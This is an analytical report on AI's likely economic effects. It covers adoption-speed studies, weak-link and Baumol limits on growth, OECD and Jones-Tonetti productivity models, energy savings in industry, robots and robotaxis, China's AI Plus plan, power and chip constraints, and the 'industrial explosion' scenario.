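Two 2026 studies of programmers show that the size of a gain from AI depends on where researchers measure it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues) followed 802 developers at a company whose management had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double, and the share later reversed did not rise. Determined managers can evidently change working habits fast. But developers who know their employer is counting pull requests can split their work into smaller ones, so output measured more broadly may have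 risen by less.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match. At the top of that range, each release took more than twice as much coding as before. Some of the extra code may have made the releases better, but much of it probably waited for people to review it, test it or decide whether customers wanted it.

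A forecaster who measured the gain per use by coding activity would get a figure six times as large as one who measured it by releases. The gap could shrink as companies reorganize and let AI do more of the testing and reviewing. The software industry uses AI more than almost any other, so other industries will probably have a gap too.

### Do institutions set the pace?

Tawil, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, sorts opinion on AI and jobs into three groups. The *alarmed* expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labor within roughly a decade. They include Dario Amodei, who has said that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within one to five years. The *patient* expect AI to replace and assist workers gradually, over several decades or more. They include Acemoglu and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The *excited* expect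 AI to create more work for people than it removes. Some of them, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, trust markets to achieve this. Others, such as the economists David Autor and Erik Brynjolfsson, think it depends on policy and on how firms use AI.

Disagreement about the speed of adoption is mainly between the alarmed and the patient. The excited can accept either pace; Brynjolfsson, for example, co-wrote the manufacturing study. Not all of the patient doubt that AGI is near. Sarma and colleagues describe a group of "economic skeptics" who may expect very capable AI soon but economic transformation only in the 2040s or later.

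Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known argument for gradual change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect transformative effects to be "slow (on the timescale of decades)" because companies, professions and regulators change slowly, however quickly AI improves. For example, a hospital that buys a better diagnostic model must still decide who is liable for its mistakes, and the model's higher test score doesn't make that decision any faster.

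Poor reliability is another obstacle. Narayanan and Kapoor call a system reliable if it behaves consistently and fails in predictable ways. In their tests, which covered models up to OpenAI's from the end of 2025, reliability improved only modestly over nearly two years, while capability improved rapidly. Tawil explains that a model that is right 99 percent of the time may still need a person to check all of its work, because nobody knows in advance where the errors are.

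The history of electricity, the manufacturing study and the small number of firms reporting higher profits all support the view that firms will adopt AI slowly. But institutions change at different speeds. The company that ordered its programmers to double their output changed far faster than a hospital could, and firms move faster when a competitor threatens them. Past cases also can't show that adoption would stay slow whatever AI could do, because electric motors couldn't help firms install them, whereas AI might help with its own adoption.

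### Can general agents speed up their own adoption?

Most of the work of adopting AI is cognitive. Someone has to find the data, connect the programs, rewrite the procedures and train the staff. New employees adapt to a company by reading the manuals, asking colleagues and learning which rules people actually follow, so the company doesn't have to redesign itself for each of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner and others expect AI agents that companies can bring in the same way, as "drop-in remote workers." Such agents could also be copied, so a lesson learned in one office could be available in a thousand others the next day. Sarma and colleagues cite a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which even partial automation of cognitive work speeds up further adoption.

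This is the main route by which general ability could turn slow adoption into fast adoption, so each part of the argument needs checking.

Doing the technical part of a rollout quickly is already plausible without AGI. Coding agents can write much of the software that connects one system to another, and engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic told Tawil's sources that AI now does almost all their coding. But firms also have to redesign jobs, negotiate and get approvals. Suppose introducing AI in an insurance company takes three years, one of which goes to data and software. Agents that did that year's work ten times faster would cut the total to about two years and one month. To get much below two years, they would have to speed up the other work as well.

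Knowledge of the workplace is harder to get. Appel and colleagues found that using AI for complex work depends on giving it the right context, which may require costly investment in data and organization to gather. An agent could search old files and interview staff, but some of what it needs exists only in people's heads, and workers who expect the agent to replace them have little reason to share what they know. The old factories that lost productivity when they dropped their shop-floor reviews show how valuable such knowledge can be.

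A new employee also keeps learning. Tawil reports podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that current models can't do this, because a user's corrections don't change the model itself. Developers work around the problem with notes and software that carry information from one session to the next. This can help a great deal. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 jumped when software preserved its reasoning between steps. It is still unclear whether notes can replace a year's experience in a particular office. The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on freelance projects that last several days, and in March 2026 the best system met the human standard in only 4.17 percent of them. Stronger models have appeared since, so that score is out of date, but the test is closer to a remote worker's job than most exams are.

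Even a very capable agent needs permission to act. Doctors and lawyers need licenses, and a company that lets an agent approve loans remains responsible for the losses. An agent could draft an application to a regulator in an hour but would still have to wait as long as any other applicant for a decision. Governments could change these rules, and would face pressure to do so if other countries changed theirs first. Many industries also have few such rules. In the manufacturing study, only about 1 percent of factory managers named uncertainty about regulations or standards as a barrier to AI.

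A new company built around AI has no old procedures to replace and no staff to retrain. Tawil cites an experiment in which startups randomly chosen to receive training in uses for AI earned 1.9 times as much revenue as those that were not. If new firms take customers from older ones, an industry can reorganise even if most of its existing companies never do. This could happen quickly in software or marketing, but a new steelmaker or hospital would still need buildings, equipment and permits.

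The adoption figures give little sign so far that better AI speeds up its own spread. Under the Census Bureau's older question, the share of firms using AI rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025. If all firms eventually adopt AI, this implies an r of about 0.5, the same as in the following year, although models improved enormously over the whole period. This evidence is weak because a yes-or-no question doesn't measure how much firms use AI, and because the later rise is somewhat steeper than the earlier one if only half of firms ever adopt it. Sarma and colleagues add that today's figures may be a poor guide to agents that can solve their own deployment problems, because no firm has had such agents yet. A better test would measure whether firms redesign work sooner after buying AI as agents improve, but none of the large surveys tracks this.

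Even if agents do speed up adoption, the effect on growth may be temporary. Appel and colleagues credit Anton Korinek with the observation that AI could play the part skilled workers played in the past, working out how to use new technology in unfamiliar settings. Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps modeled that part in 1966:

growth of technology in use = Φ × (T − A)/A

Here A is the level of technology that firms actually use, T is the best available, and Φ measures how good the workforce is at putting new technology to use. In the long run A grows as fast as T, and the percentage gap between them settles at T's growth rate divided by Φ. If T grows by 2 percent a year and Φ is 0.05, the best technology stays 40 percent ahead of common practice. If AI then doubles Φ, growth in A jumps to 4 percent at first but returns to 2 percent as the gap narrows to 20 percent. This one-time gain leaves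 firms with technology about 17 percent better than they would otherwise have used. Growth would stay higher only if T itself grew faster, for example because AI sped up research.

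## How unautomated work limits the gain from automated work

The pace of adoption determines when the savings from AI arrive, but how much they add to national output also depends on the work that AI leaves to people. Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

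### Ten tasks in a pump factory

Suppose a factory employs 100 people to make pumps. Each pump requires ten tasks, and each task takes one person an hour. Three are office tasks, such as ordering parts and planning production. The other seven, including machining, assembly and testing, are on the shop floor. Ten people work on each task, so the factory makes ten pumps an hour.

AI then takes over the three office tasks at no cost. If the 30 office workers leave, the payroll falls by 30 percent, but the factory still makes ten pumps an hour because every pump needs an hour of assembly and only ten people assemble. If the 30 retrain and spread out over the shop floor, each of the seven remaining tasks has about 14 people and output rises by 43 percent. Output would double if AI took over five tasks instead of three and the freed workers moved to the other five, but it would not rise any further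 if AI only got better at ordering parts.

Economists call such tasks complements, because more of one is worth little without more of the others. A task that holds back the rest is a weak link. The idea goes back to Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Jones's example, the iPhone depends on design, manufacturing, marketing, retail and customer management, and failure at any step can greatly reduce its value.

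### The ceiling on output

The pump factory is an extreme case because extra planning can't replace any assembly. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one kind of work can replace another, and in the factory it is zero. At σ = 0.5, a 10 percent fall in the relative price of one kind of work raises its relative use by only about 5 percent.

For an economy with many equally important tasks, the standard formula is

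Y = (average of y_i^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where y_i is the output of task i. When σ is below one, the exponent on y_i is negative. If AI makes a task free and unlimited, y_i becomes infinite and its term shrinks to zero. Only the terms for the remaining share of tasks, 1 − s, are left. The L workers, who used to cover all the tasks, now crowd into the remaining ones, so each of these gets L/(1 − s) workers instead of L. Output rises from L to

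Y = L × (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5 the exponent is −2. Making 30 percent of work free multiplies output by 1/0.7², or about 2, and making half free multiplies it by 4. If the displaced workers don't move, the exponent is only −σ/(1−σ), which is −1 at σ = 0.5. The figures in brackets below are the extra growth, in percentage points a year, if the change takes ten years.

| Share of work that becomes free | Workers move, σ = 0.5 | Workers move, σ = 0 | Workers don't move, σ = 0.5 | Workers don't move, σ = 0 |
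|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 times (7.4) | 1.4 times (3.6) | 1.4 times (3.6) | no gain |
| 50% | 4 times (14.9) | 2 times (7.2) | 2 times (7.2) | no gain |
| 90% | 100 times (58) | 10 times (26) | 10 times (26) | no gain |

The figures for workers who move are upper bounds. AI is never free, because it needs chips, electricity and, for physical work, robots. If AI did half of all work at a tenth of the old cost, output at σ = 0.5 would rise 2.3-fold, compared with fourfold if AI were free, and about a quarter of all spending would still go to the automated half. Displaced workers also can't move freely. An accountant may need years to become an electrician, and some will retire instead. If only half of them find new work, the fourfold gain becomes threefold. Output could exceed these bounds only if something else changed, for example if AI also made people better at the work they keep.

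### A large gain that ends

Automating half of all work could make a country far richer, even after large deductions from the estimated gain. It would not require AGI, since cognitive work makes up 62.4 percent of all work in the model by Korinek and colleagues.

If the fourfold gain came within five years, output would grow by 32 percent a year during those years. That exceeds the 30 percent threshold for "explosive growth" in Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review of the arguments for and against such growth. Rapid automation is one of the three routes they consider, and they accept that the resulting surge might be temporary.

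Once AI had taken over its half, growth would return to its old rate. To keep it high, AI would have to go on taking over what remains. If the share of work left to people shrinks by x percent a year, the formula gives

growth from automation = x/(1 − σ)

At σ = 0.5, growth of 10 percent a year requires the human share to shrink by 5 percent a year. That share would fall to about 60 percent after ten years, 36 percent after twenty and 13 percent after forty. The tasks that remain are presumably the hardest to automate.

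AGI that does only cognitive work faces the same limit. Automating all 62.4 percent would multiply output by about 7 at σ = 0.5 and by 2.7 at σ = 0. Growth would then fall back unless robots took over physical work or AI sped up research.

### Baumol's cost disease

Industries are complements too. A family that pays less for software and legal advice still needs housing, childcare and sometimes surgery. In 1967 the economist William Baumol described the consequences, now known as Baumol's cost disease. When productivity rises in one sector, employers there can pay more, and employers elsewhere have to match them to keep their staff, even though those workers produce no more than before. Their services become more expensive, and a growing share of spending and jobs goes to the sectors where productivity grows slowly.

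Suppose productivity rises by 4 percent a year in half of the economy and not at all in the other half, so overall growth starts at 2 percent. If people keep buying the two kinds of output in fixed proportions, the improving half accounts for only 20 percent of spending after 35 years. Overall growth has then fallen to 0.8 percent, even though productivity in the improving half is still rising by 4 percent a year.

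Healthcare may be having this effect now. Healthcare employment in the United States, Britain and Japan has grown three to four times as fast as total payrolls since the end of 2023, according to the data company Haver Analytics. The main causes are aging populations and treatment backlogs, not AI. But measured productivity usually grows slowly in healthcare, so the shift of workers into it makes a national productivity boom harder to achieve.

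### The OECD's model of uneven gains

AI's early gains are very uneven, so *Miracle or Myth* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) describes a model, built by OECD economists, that estimates the gain for each industry before adding them up. The inputs for each industry are much like Acemoglu's: exposure to AI, expected adoption over ten years and the gain per use. The 2026 version covers 65 American industries. Its *Supplemental Appendix to “Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI”* reviews seven experiments and similar studies, which found an average improvement of 37 percent on the tasks they tested.

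The total gain has three parts. The first is the direct gain within each industry. The second comes from supply chains, since cheaper software or banking also lowers a carmaker's costs. The third is the Baumol effect, which reduces the total if industries with small gains become a larger part of the economy.

Filippucci and colleagues ran five scenarios. The first two differ in how quickly firms adopt AI and how much it can do, and both let workers and capital move freely between sectors. The other three assume that workers cannot move between sectors and that demand hardly responds to prices. In two of these, the gains concentrate in knowledge-intensive services such as finance and information technology. In the last, AI works with robots, so manual work benefits too and the total gain is larger. The main scenarios add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to American TFP growth, or 0.4 to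 0.9 points to labor productivity growth.

A follow-up study, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025), compares slow, medium and fast AI adoption across the G7. It estimates that AI adds 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth in countries such as the United States and Britain. The gains are up to 50 percent smaller in several other G7 countries, which have smaller finance and information technology sectors and are likely to adopt AI more slowly.

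In the 2026 version, Filippucci and colleagues find that the Baumol effect takes little away from gains of this size if demand shifts easily enough between sectors or if workers and capital can move. For example, suppose sectors that make up 30 percent of GDP become 20 percent more productive and the rest don't change. Weighting each sector by its size, as Hulten's theorem does, gives a total gain of 5.6 percent. If the elasticity of substitution between sectors (σ) is 0.5, the gain is 5.4 percent when workers can move and 5.3 percent when they can't. It falls to 3.1 percent if σ is only 0.1 and workers can't move.

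If those same sectors instead became ten times as productive, Hulten's theorem would predict a doubling of GDP. At σ = 0.5, the gain would be 58 percent if workers could move and 37 percent if they couldn't. The Baumol effect is therefore a strong objection to a forecast of explosive growth from AI that transforms only a few industries, though it does little to undermine a forecast of half a point a year.

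### Weak links in American data

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate how much past growth depended on machines taking over more tasks. They had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and judge what share machines did in each decade. In American private business, the share rose from a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. In an average year, machines took on 1.7 percent of the tasks people still did.

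At σ = 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti use, x/(1 − σ) is 2.4 percent a year. Labor productivity, adjusted for labor's share of income, grew by 2.3 percent a year. These figures make seventy years of growth seem consistent with the ceiling formula, with its effect spread gradually over the period.

Jones and Tonetti also calculated what would have happened if automation had stopped spreading in 1950 while existing machines kept improving. Private business would have lost at least 87 percent of its TFP growth. If automation had stopped spreading in carmaking in 1987, carmakers would have lost at least 57 percent of their TFP growth over the next thirty years. Robots would have become faster at the same welding and painting jobs, but the other jobs would have stayed as slow as before.

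These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's judgments, which Jones and Tonetti called the key "weak link" in their January draft. If the true automation rate was half ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between productivity growth in machines and in people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. That would remove most of the case for automation as the main source of past growth.

Jones and Tonetti first consider a future with unlimited free software. Software is about 2 percent of GDP, so GDP would rise by about 2 percent at σ = 0.5 and by less than 1 percent at σ = 0.3. Free cognitive labor, which they put at a third of GDP, would add only about 18 percent. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones similarly estimates in a later article that replacing all cognitive labor, counted there as half of all inputs, would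 raise GDP by 19 percent.

These low figures assume that the displaced workers stay idle. In the one-third example, half of all labor income goes to cognitive workers. If they all moved into the remaining work, without additional machines, the same equations would give a gain of about 48 percent instead of 18. Extra equipment would raise the gain further. Whether displaced workers find new work therefore affects the result more than any further improvement in the AI.

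The full model adds feedback. New ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti summarize the strength of this loop in one number:

Φ ≈ (growth in people's own productivity + x/(1 − σ)) / growth in output

Growth eventually explodes if Φ is above one. If AI continues the historical pattern, Φ is about (0.5 + 2.4)/3, or just under one. Growth then reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent above their old trend, compared with 19 percent in the January draft. If machines throughout the economy instead improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, Φ is about two, and growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040 in Jones's slides from May.

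Jones and Tonetti also vary whether machines can eventually do every task. In one version, people always do 3 percent of tasks, and growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve. In another, machines take over every task and growth explodes. But if AI continues the historical pattern, the two versions give indistinguishable results for the next 75 years. Over that period, how fast automation spreads matters much more than whether it is ever complete.

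### Can firms redesign around the bottleneck?

The ceiling on output depends strongly on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If half of all work becomes free and workers move to the other half, output rises 2.7-fold when σ is 0.3, fourfold when it is 0.5 and sixteenfold when it is 0.75. When σ is 1 or higher, there is no ceiling.

Economists don't know σ precisely. Jones and Tonetti infer it from studies of how easily capital replaces labor, including a meta-analysis with a mean of 0.3 and newer studies with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these figures as upper limits on σ, because firms can also replace workers by automating new tasks. Korinek and colleagues use a value of 0.5, which originally comes from an estimate across just three broad groups of occupations.

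Computers' share of American business income has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, while the amount of computing has grown enormously. This is indirect evidence for a σ below one, which would make the share fall as computing becomes more abundant. But the share rose during the dot-com boom, probably because firms were finding new uses for computing, even though it was also getting much cheaper then.

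Firms can also change what they make. If planning becomes free and assembly stays expensive, the pump manufacturer could design a pump with fewer parts. Redesign takes new tooling and often a new plant, so σ is probably lower over five years than over thirty. Within a task, how easily AI replaces labor depends on scale, because training or adapting a model has a fixed cost that is easier to justify for a million inspections than for a thousand. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates the elasticity between labor and AI from such costs instead of assuming it is constant.

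In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that new ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model improve machines across all tasks, whereas inventors have strong incentives to work on the bottlenecks. He also doubts that parameters estimated from the past forty years will stay the same once AI can do research or act as a digital worker. These are reasonable criticisms of a model fitted to history, but inventors had the same incentives in the past, and estimates of σ already reflect whatever redesign firms managed. American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, the car and the computer. To raise growth above that rate, AI has to be better at removing bottlenecks than those technologies were.

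In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blog Bayesian Investor predicts robots that can do general labor as well as a typical person by about 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. On this view, σ stops mattering once human labor is no longer the weak link. Growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model if machines can do everything, so the disagreement is mostly about dates. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep rewiring old buildings and caring for dementia patients for several decades. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, leaving energy and other physical inputs as the main limits.

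## Factories, transport and energy: what physical industries need

Most of the estimates so far concern office work, but steelmakers, freight companies and power utilities rely on people and machines to make or move things. AI can affect these industries through software that runs existing plants better, specialized machines that weld or drive, and perhaps one day general-purpose robots that can do most manual jobs.

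### What existing AI could save by 2035

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, has built a scenario that includes no improvement in AI. For the "Widespread Adoption Case" in *Energy and AI* (2025), the agency took savings from published case studies of applications that companies already use and scaled them up to whole sectors in 2035. It assumed that firms overcome many of today's obstacles, but made allowances for regions with poor digital infrastructure. It left out "futuristic" uses because nobody knows their effects. The agency calls the case ambitious and warns that it may not happen.

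The savings below are in exajoules (EJ). One exajoule is about 278 terawatt-hours (TWh), and the world's final energy consumption is about 450 EJ a year.

| Sector | Saving in 2035 | Saving at full technical potential |
|---|---|---|
| Steel, cement, chemicals and other energy-intensive industry | 3 EJ | no separate figure |
| Other industry, such as electronics and machinery | 5.2 EJ | 7.5 EJ |
| Transport | 4.5 EJ | about 14 EJ |
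| Buildings | 1.1 EJ | 1.8 EJ |

In transport, most of the saving comes from better routes, fuller trucks and smoother driving. In buildings, it comes from heating and cooling systems that adjust to the weather and the number of people inside.

The agency's update, *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), puts the total at about 13.5 EJ, or 3 percent of the energy the world uses. This would raise the level of productivity across the whole economy only slightly. If energy makes up 8 percent of all costs, for example, Hulten's theorem gives a productivity gain of about 0.24 percent over the decade.

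The estimate leaves out much of what manufacturers want from AI, such as fewer breakdowns, less wasted material and lower labor costs. It also excludes rebound effects, in which people use more of something because it has become cheaper. Spencer and Singh estimate separately that faster economic growth from AI could raise energy demand by 6 to 19 EJ in 2035, which could cancel the whole saving.

Few of the obstacles the IEA names concern AI's intelligence. Companies don't share data, old equipment has no sensors, regulators move slowly and customers may not trust automated systems. In the agency's later survey of energy companies, the most commonly named obstacle was a lack of digital skills among their staff. More capable AI could make up for some missing skills, but it can't get data from a meter that isn't connected. According to Spencer and Singh, 43 percent of the world's electricity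 meters are smart meters, and little more than a quarter of cars have a digital connection.

### Software for existing plants

A steelworks or cement plant already records temperatures, fuel flows and product quality. Engineers can train a model on several years of these records to predict how changing the settings will affect the product and the fuel bill. The model then recommends better settings or applies them itself. It only needs to be accurate for that plant.

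Gains in heavy industry are modest because operators have been saving fuel for decades. ArcelorMittal cut energy use by 3 percent at a steel plant in Luxembourg and expected to recover its investment in less than two years. A Czech cement plant cut energy use by 2.2 percent and fuel costs by 4.1 percent. Factories in lighter industries have more to gain. Showcase plants in Erlangen, Guadalajara and Wuxi reduced their energy intensity by 25 to 42 percent, but they used robots and other digital tools as well as AI. The IEA expects a reduction of only about 8 percent for light industry as a whole, where many smaller firms have hardly digitized their production.

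Narrow software can spread widely even in an old industry. The German startup Alcemy sells software that predicts cement quality, which lets plants use less clinker, the ingredient that takes the most energy to make. It reduced the clinker share by about 3.5 percent on average, and by 2025 more than a third of German cement plants used it. But fewer than a fifth of industrial companies worldwide had introduced any industrial AI tools by then.

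Power lines can have unused capacity for reasons unrelated to AI. Grid operators usually give each line a fixed limit, although a line can safely carry more when cold or windy weather cools it. If operators measure the conditions and adjust the limit, a line can typically carry 20 to 30 percent more for about 90 percent of the year. The IEA estimates that this could free up 115 to 175 gigawatts of transmission capacity worldwide, far more cheaply than building new lines. AI helps operators decide how to use the extra capacity, but the technique works without it. Cautious utilities and a lack of financial incentives have slowed adoption.

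More general AI could still make plant software cheaper to introduce. Specialists currently have to build or adapt a model for each site. An agent that could do this work would make the software affordable for smaller factories, though they would still need sensors.

### Robots and vehicles with one job

Factories have used robots since the 1960s, mostly for repetitive work such as welding and moving parts. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted more than 600,000 new industrial robots in 2025, up 11 percent from the year before, after several flat years (IFR, 2026). These figures supersede Spencer and Singh's April 2026 account, which described installations as still roughly flat.

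The number of industrial robots in use rose by 9 percent to 5 million, a pace that would double the stock in about eight years. The figures also imply that factories retired about 190,000 robots, or one in 25, so they stay in use for a long time. US factories installed 38,000 robots in 2025, according to the IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026). Carmakers bought 13,500 of them, slightly fewer than the year before, while demand from the food industry grew.

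Robots are spreading faster outside factories than inside them. Companies bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, an increase of 24 percent. About 117,000 of these work in transport and logistics, for example carrying goods around warehouses. AI lets such robots recognize objects and plan paths that nobody programmed in advance, but each still does a narrow range of jobs.

Driving is an example of a complete job that a specialized system can take over. Waymo, a sister company of Google, began as a Google project in 2009 and opened fully driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It gave 4 million driverless rides in 2024, when it matched its competitor Lyft's 22 percent share of the San Francisco market. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week, or about 26 million a year. Waymo has grown rapidly but is still much smaller than Uber, which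 handled roughly 270 million trips and deliveries a week in late 2025.

Waymo's system doesn't need to know about accounting or medicine, but it has to handle almost anything that can happen on a road. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets.

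Fortune reports that in Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But the whole fleet runs on the same software, so one kind of mistake can stop a service across the country, whereas the authorities can deal with a bad human driver by suspending one license. The shared software also means that a correction can reach every car at once.

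Broader understanding might prevent some of these failures. Spencer and Singh describe systems that use general knowledge to predict, for example, that a child may follow a football into the street. Such knowledge could also help a car interpret roadworks. These systems would not require AI that can do all cognitive work, but the company would still have to show that the new system was safe.

### Humanoid robots

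A humanoid robot could work in buildings designed for people and move from one job to another. To be useful, it would have to handle unfamiliar objects, move safely near people, recover from its mistakes and learn a new job without months of programming. It would not have to negotiate contracts or design products. A robot could therefore be general-purpose in manual work without being AGI in the sense used here.

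Few humanoid robots do paid work yet. The research company Omdia counted about 13,000 shipped worldwide in 2025, or about one for every 46 industrial robots installed. Many of them went to laboratories or demonstrations. In one of the longer factory trials, a robot from the American company Figure AI worked at BMW's plant in South Carolina for about 11 months. Figure reported in November 2025 that the robot had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours. The trial showed that a humanoid can work on a real production line, but the robot did only one repetitive job.

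Hardware is as much of an obstacle as intelligence. Spencer and Singh put the price of an industrial humanoid at $100,000 or more, though some manufacturers hope to reach $20,000 to $30,000. Some multi-purpose robots run for only one or two hours on a charge. To work a full shift, they would need batteries that store about twice as much energy per kilogram, which are about ten years away at the present rate of improvement. Swapping batteries avoids the problem in some workplaces but adds cost.

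A robot's cost per hour depends heavily on its price and reliability. Suppose a $100,000 robot lasts five years and, because of charging and breakdowns, does only 1,000 hours of useful work a year. Its purchase price comes to $20 an hour, before electricity, repairs and supervision. For a $25,000 robot that lasts as long and works 5,000 hours a year, the purchase price comes to $1 an hour. A company could get most of this twentyfold reduction from better batteries, motors and factories, and from control software that fails less often.

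Robot makers could expand with little money by the AI industry's standards. The IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* values a year's industrial robot installations at a record $16.7 billion. The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, much of it on data centers. If investors became convinced that general-purpose robots would sell, they could finance a much larger robot industry within a few years.

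### China's bet on deployment

China's cabinet, the State Council, published an "AI Plus" plan in August 2025 that covers industry, science, consumer goods, public services and government. The plan aims for an adoption rate above 70 percent for AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and above 90 percent by 2030. By 2035, AI is supposed to support a new stage of economic development.

The plan doesn't specify how officials will measure adoption. If a factory counts once it buys one AI-equipped camera, the country could meet the target with little effect on output. Surveys that ask firms whether they use AI at all have the same problem.

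China nevertheless places substantial emphasis on industry. The IFR's *Press Releases* (2026) describe a Chinese five-year plan for 2026–2030 that makes robotics central to the country's industrial system. More than half of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024 went to China, and most of those were made there. Chinese companies are also the leading suppliers of actuators, the parts that turn electricity into movement and account for more than half the value of a typical humanoid robot's components.

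China's strategy is to raise productivity by using AI throughout the economy, especially in manufacturing. Spencer and Singh conclude that it does not see competition in AI mainly as a race to AGI. About half of the difference in battery production costs between Europe and China comes from China's more efficient production, which they attribute to advanced automation. This is evidence that automation short of AGI can change which countries dominate an industry, though China's advantage also reflects years of manufacturing experience.

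### Power, chips and permits

Even excellent AI would have to work with equipment that lasts for decades. New vehicles sold each year equal roughly 6 percent of the world's fleet. Even if every new vehicle were self-driving from tomorrow, replacing the rest would take about 16 years. Robotaxis could change travel sooner because each carries many more passengers than a private car, but trucks, furnaces and heating systems don't all have such a shortcut. The IEA rates the effect of autonomous vehicles on energy use by the mid-2030s as low to medium, partly because fleets turn over slowly.

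New technologies also take a long time to reach the market. The energy technologies in the agency's sample, which includes solar panels and lithium-ion batteries, took an average of more than 30 years to go from invention to first commercial use, and another 20 to reach mass adoption. AI could shorten the search for a better battery material more easily than the years of testing and factory construction.

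The supply of electricity for AI is limited in the short run. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that data centers' electricity use will grow by about 14 percent a year, from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, when it would be about 3 percent of the world's electricity. Shortages make a much faster expansion less likely before 2030, but the agency thinks demand could exceed its main projection after that.

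The agency's November 2026 *World Energy Outlook* gives a slightly higher figure, 1,000 TWh by 2030, under governments' stated policies. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase. Grid connections, chip packaging, memory and power equipment all limit growth. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, so developers will not build all of them.

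Better AI can't quickly remove these shortages because factories have to expand first. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, an essential part of AI chips, to last at least until the end of 2027. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70 percent in 2025. Some data center developers plan to generate their own power, but they are competing for the same scarce turbines, and for a reliable supply they need 30 to 70 percent more gas plant capacity than the data center uses.

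Delays in connecting to the grid are easier to fix than some others. More than 2,500 GW of projects, including wind farms, batteries and data centers, are waiting for connections, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. The agency estimates that up to 1,600 GW of these could connect in the near term if operators got more out of existing lines and regulators allowed flexible connections. Under a flexible connection, a data center might get power sooner in return for cutting its use when the grid is under strain.

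AI work can also grow faster than its electricity supply, because the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. New uses offset much of this saving, since video generation and long agent tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer. Steelmaking has no comparable trend, and a plant that doubles its output needs close to twice the iron.

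Safety approval takes time because mistakes can cause physical harm. Grid operators, for instance, have to explain in writing why their staff made certain decisions during an incident. The IEA objected in 2025 that AI systems could not explain their decisions in this way. Today's models can write an explanation, but a regulator also has to know that it describes what actually caused the decision.

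### Robots that build robots

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, researchers at Forethought, argue that industry could overcome these limits much faster than in the past. They describe a physical counterpart to self-improving AI, with three stages.

In the first stage, AI is as good as the best engineers and managers, and it directs human workers. Every mechanic or builder can get expert instructions at each step. AI also designs better machines and organizes production. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years.

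In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots, along with the factories, mines and power stations they need. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this industrial base could double about once a year with today's physical technology and fully automated cognitive work. In the last stage, microscopic machines reproduce within days or weeks. This stage would depend on technology nobody has built, so it matters little for the next decade.

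The tenfold gain from AI-directed labor is hard to reach by moving people between jobs. About 62 percent of American workers are in cognitive occupations. If all of them moved to physical work, the number of physical workers would rise about 2.7-fold, so each worker would still have to produce almost four times as much. Longer factory hours and better machines could supply part of this increase. But in the customer service trial that Acemoglu used, an AI assistant raised speed by only 14 percent on average. Far better AI should achieve more, but a bricklayer with perfect instructions would still need time to lay the bricks.

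The second stage depends on how quickly robots can pay for their own replacement and expansion. If they put all their output into new equipment, then

growth in robots = (yearly output per robot ÷ cost of a robot and its equipment) − share that wears out each year

Suppose a robot costs $30,000, needs another $70,000 of factory, mining and power equipment, and produces $60,000 of new equipment a year. If 10 percent of everything wears out annually, the stock of robots and equipment grows by 50 percent a year and doubles in about 20 months. Counting only the robot's price would give growth of 190 percent a year and a doubling time of eight months, but it would leave out the supporting equipment, which includes chip plants that cost tens of billions of dollars.

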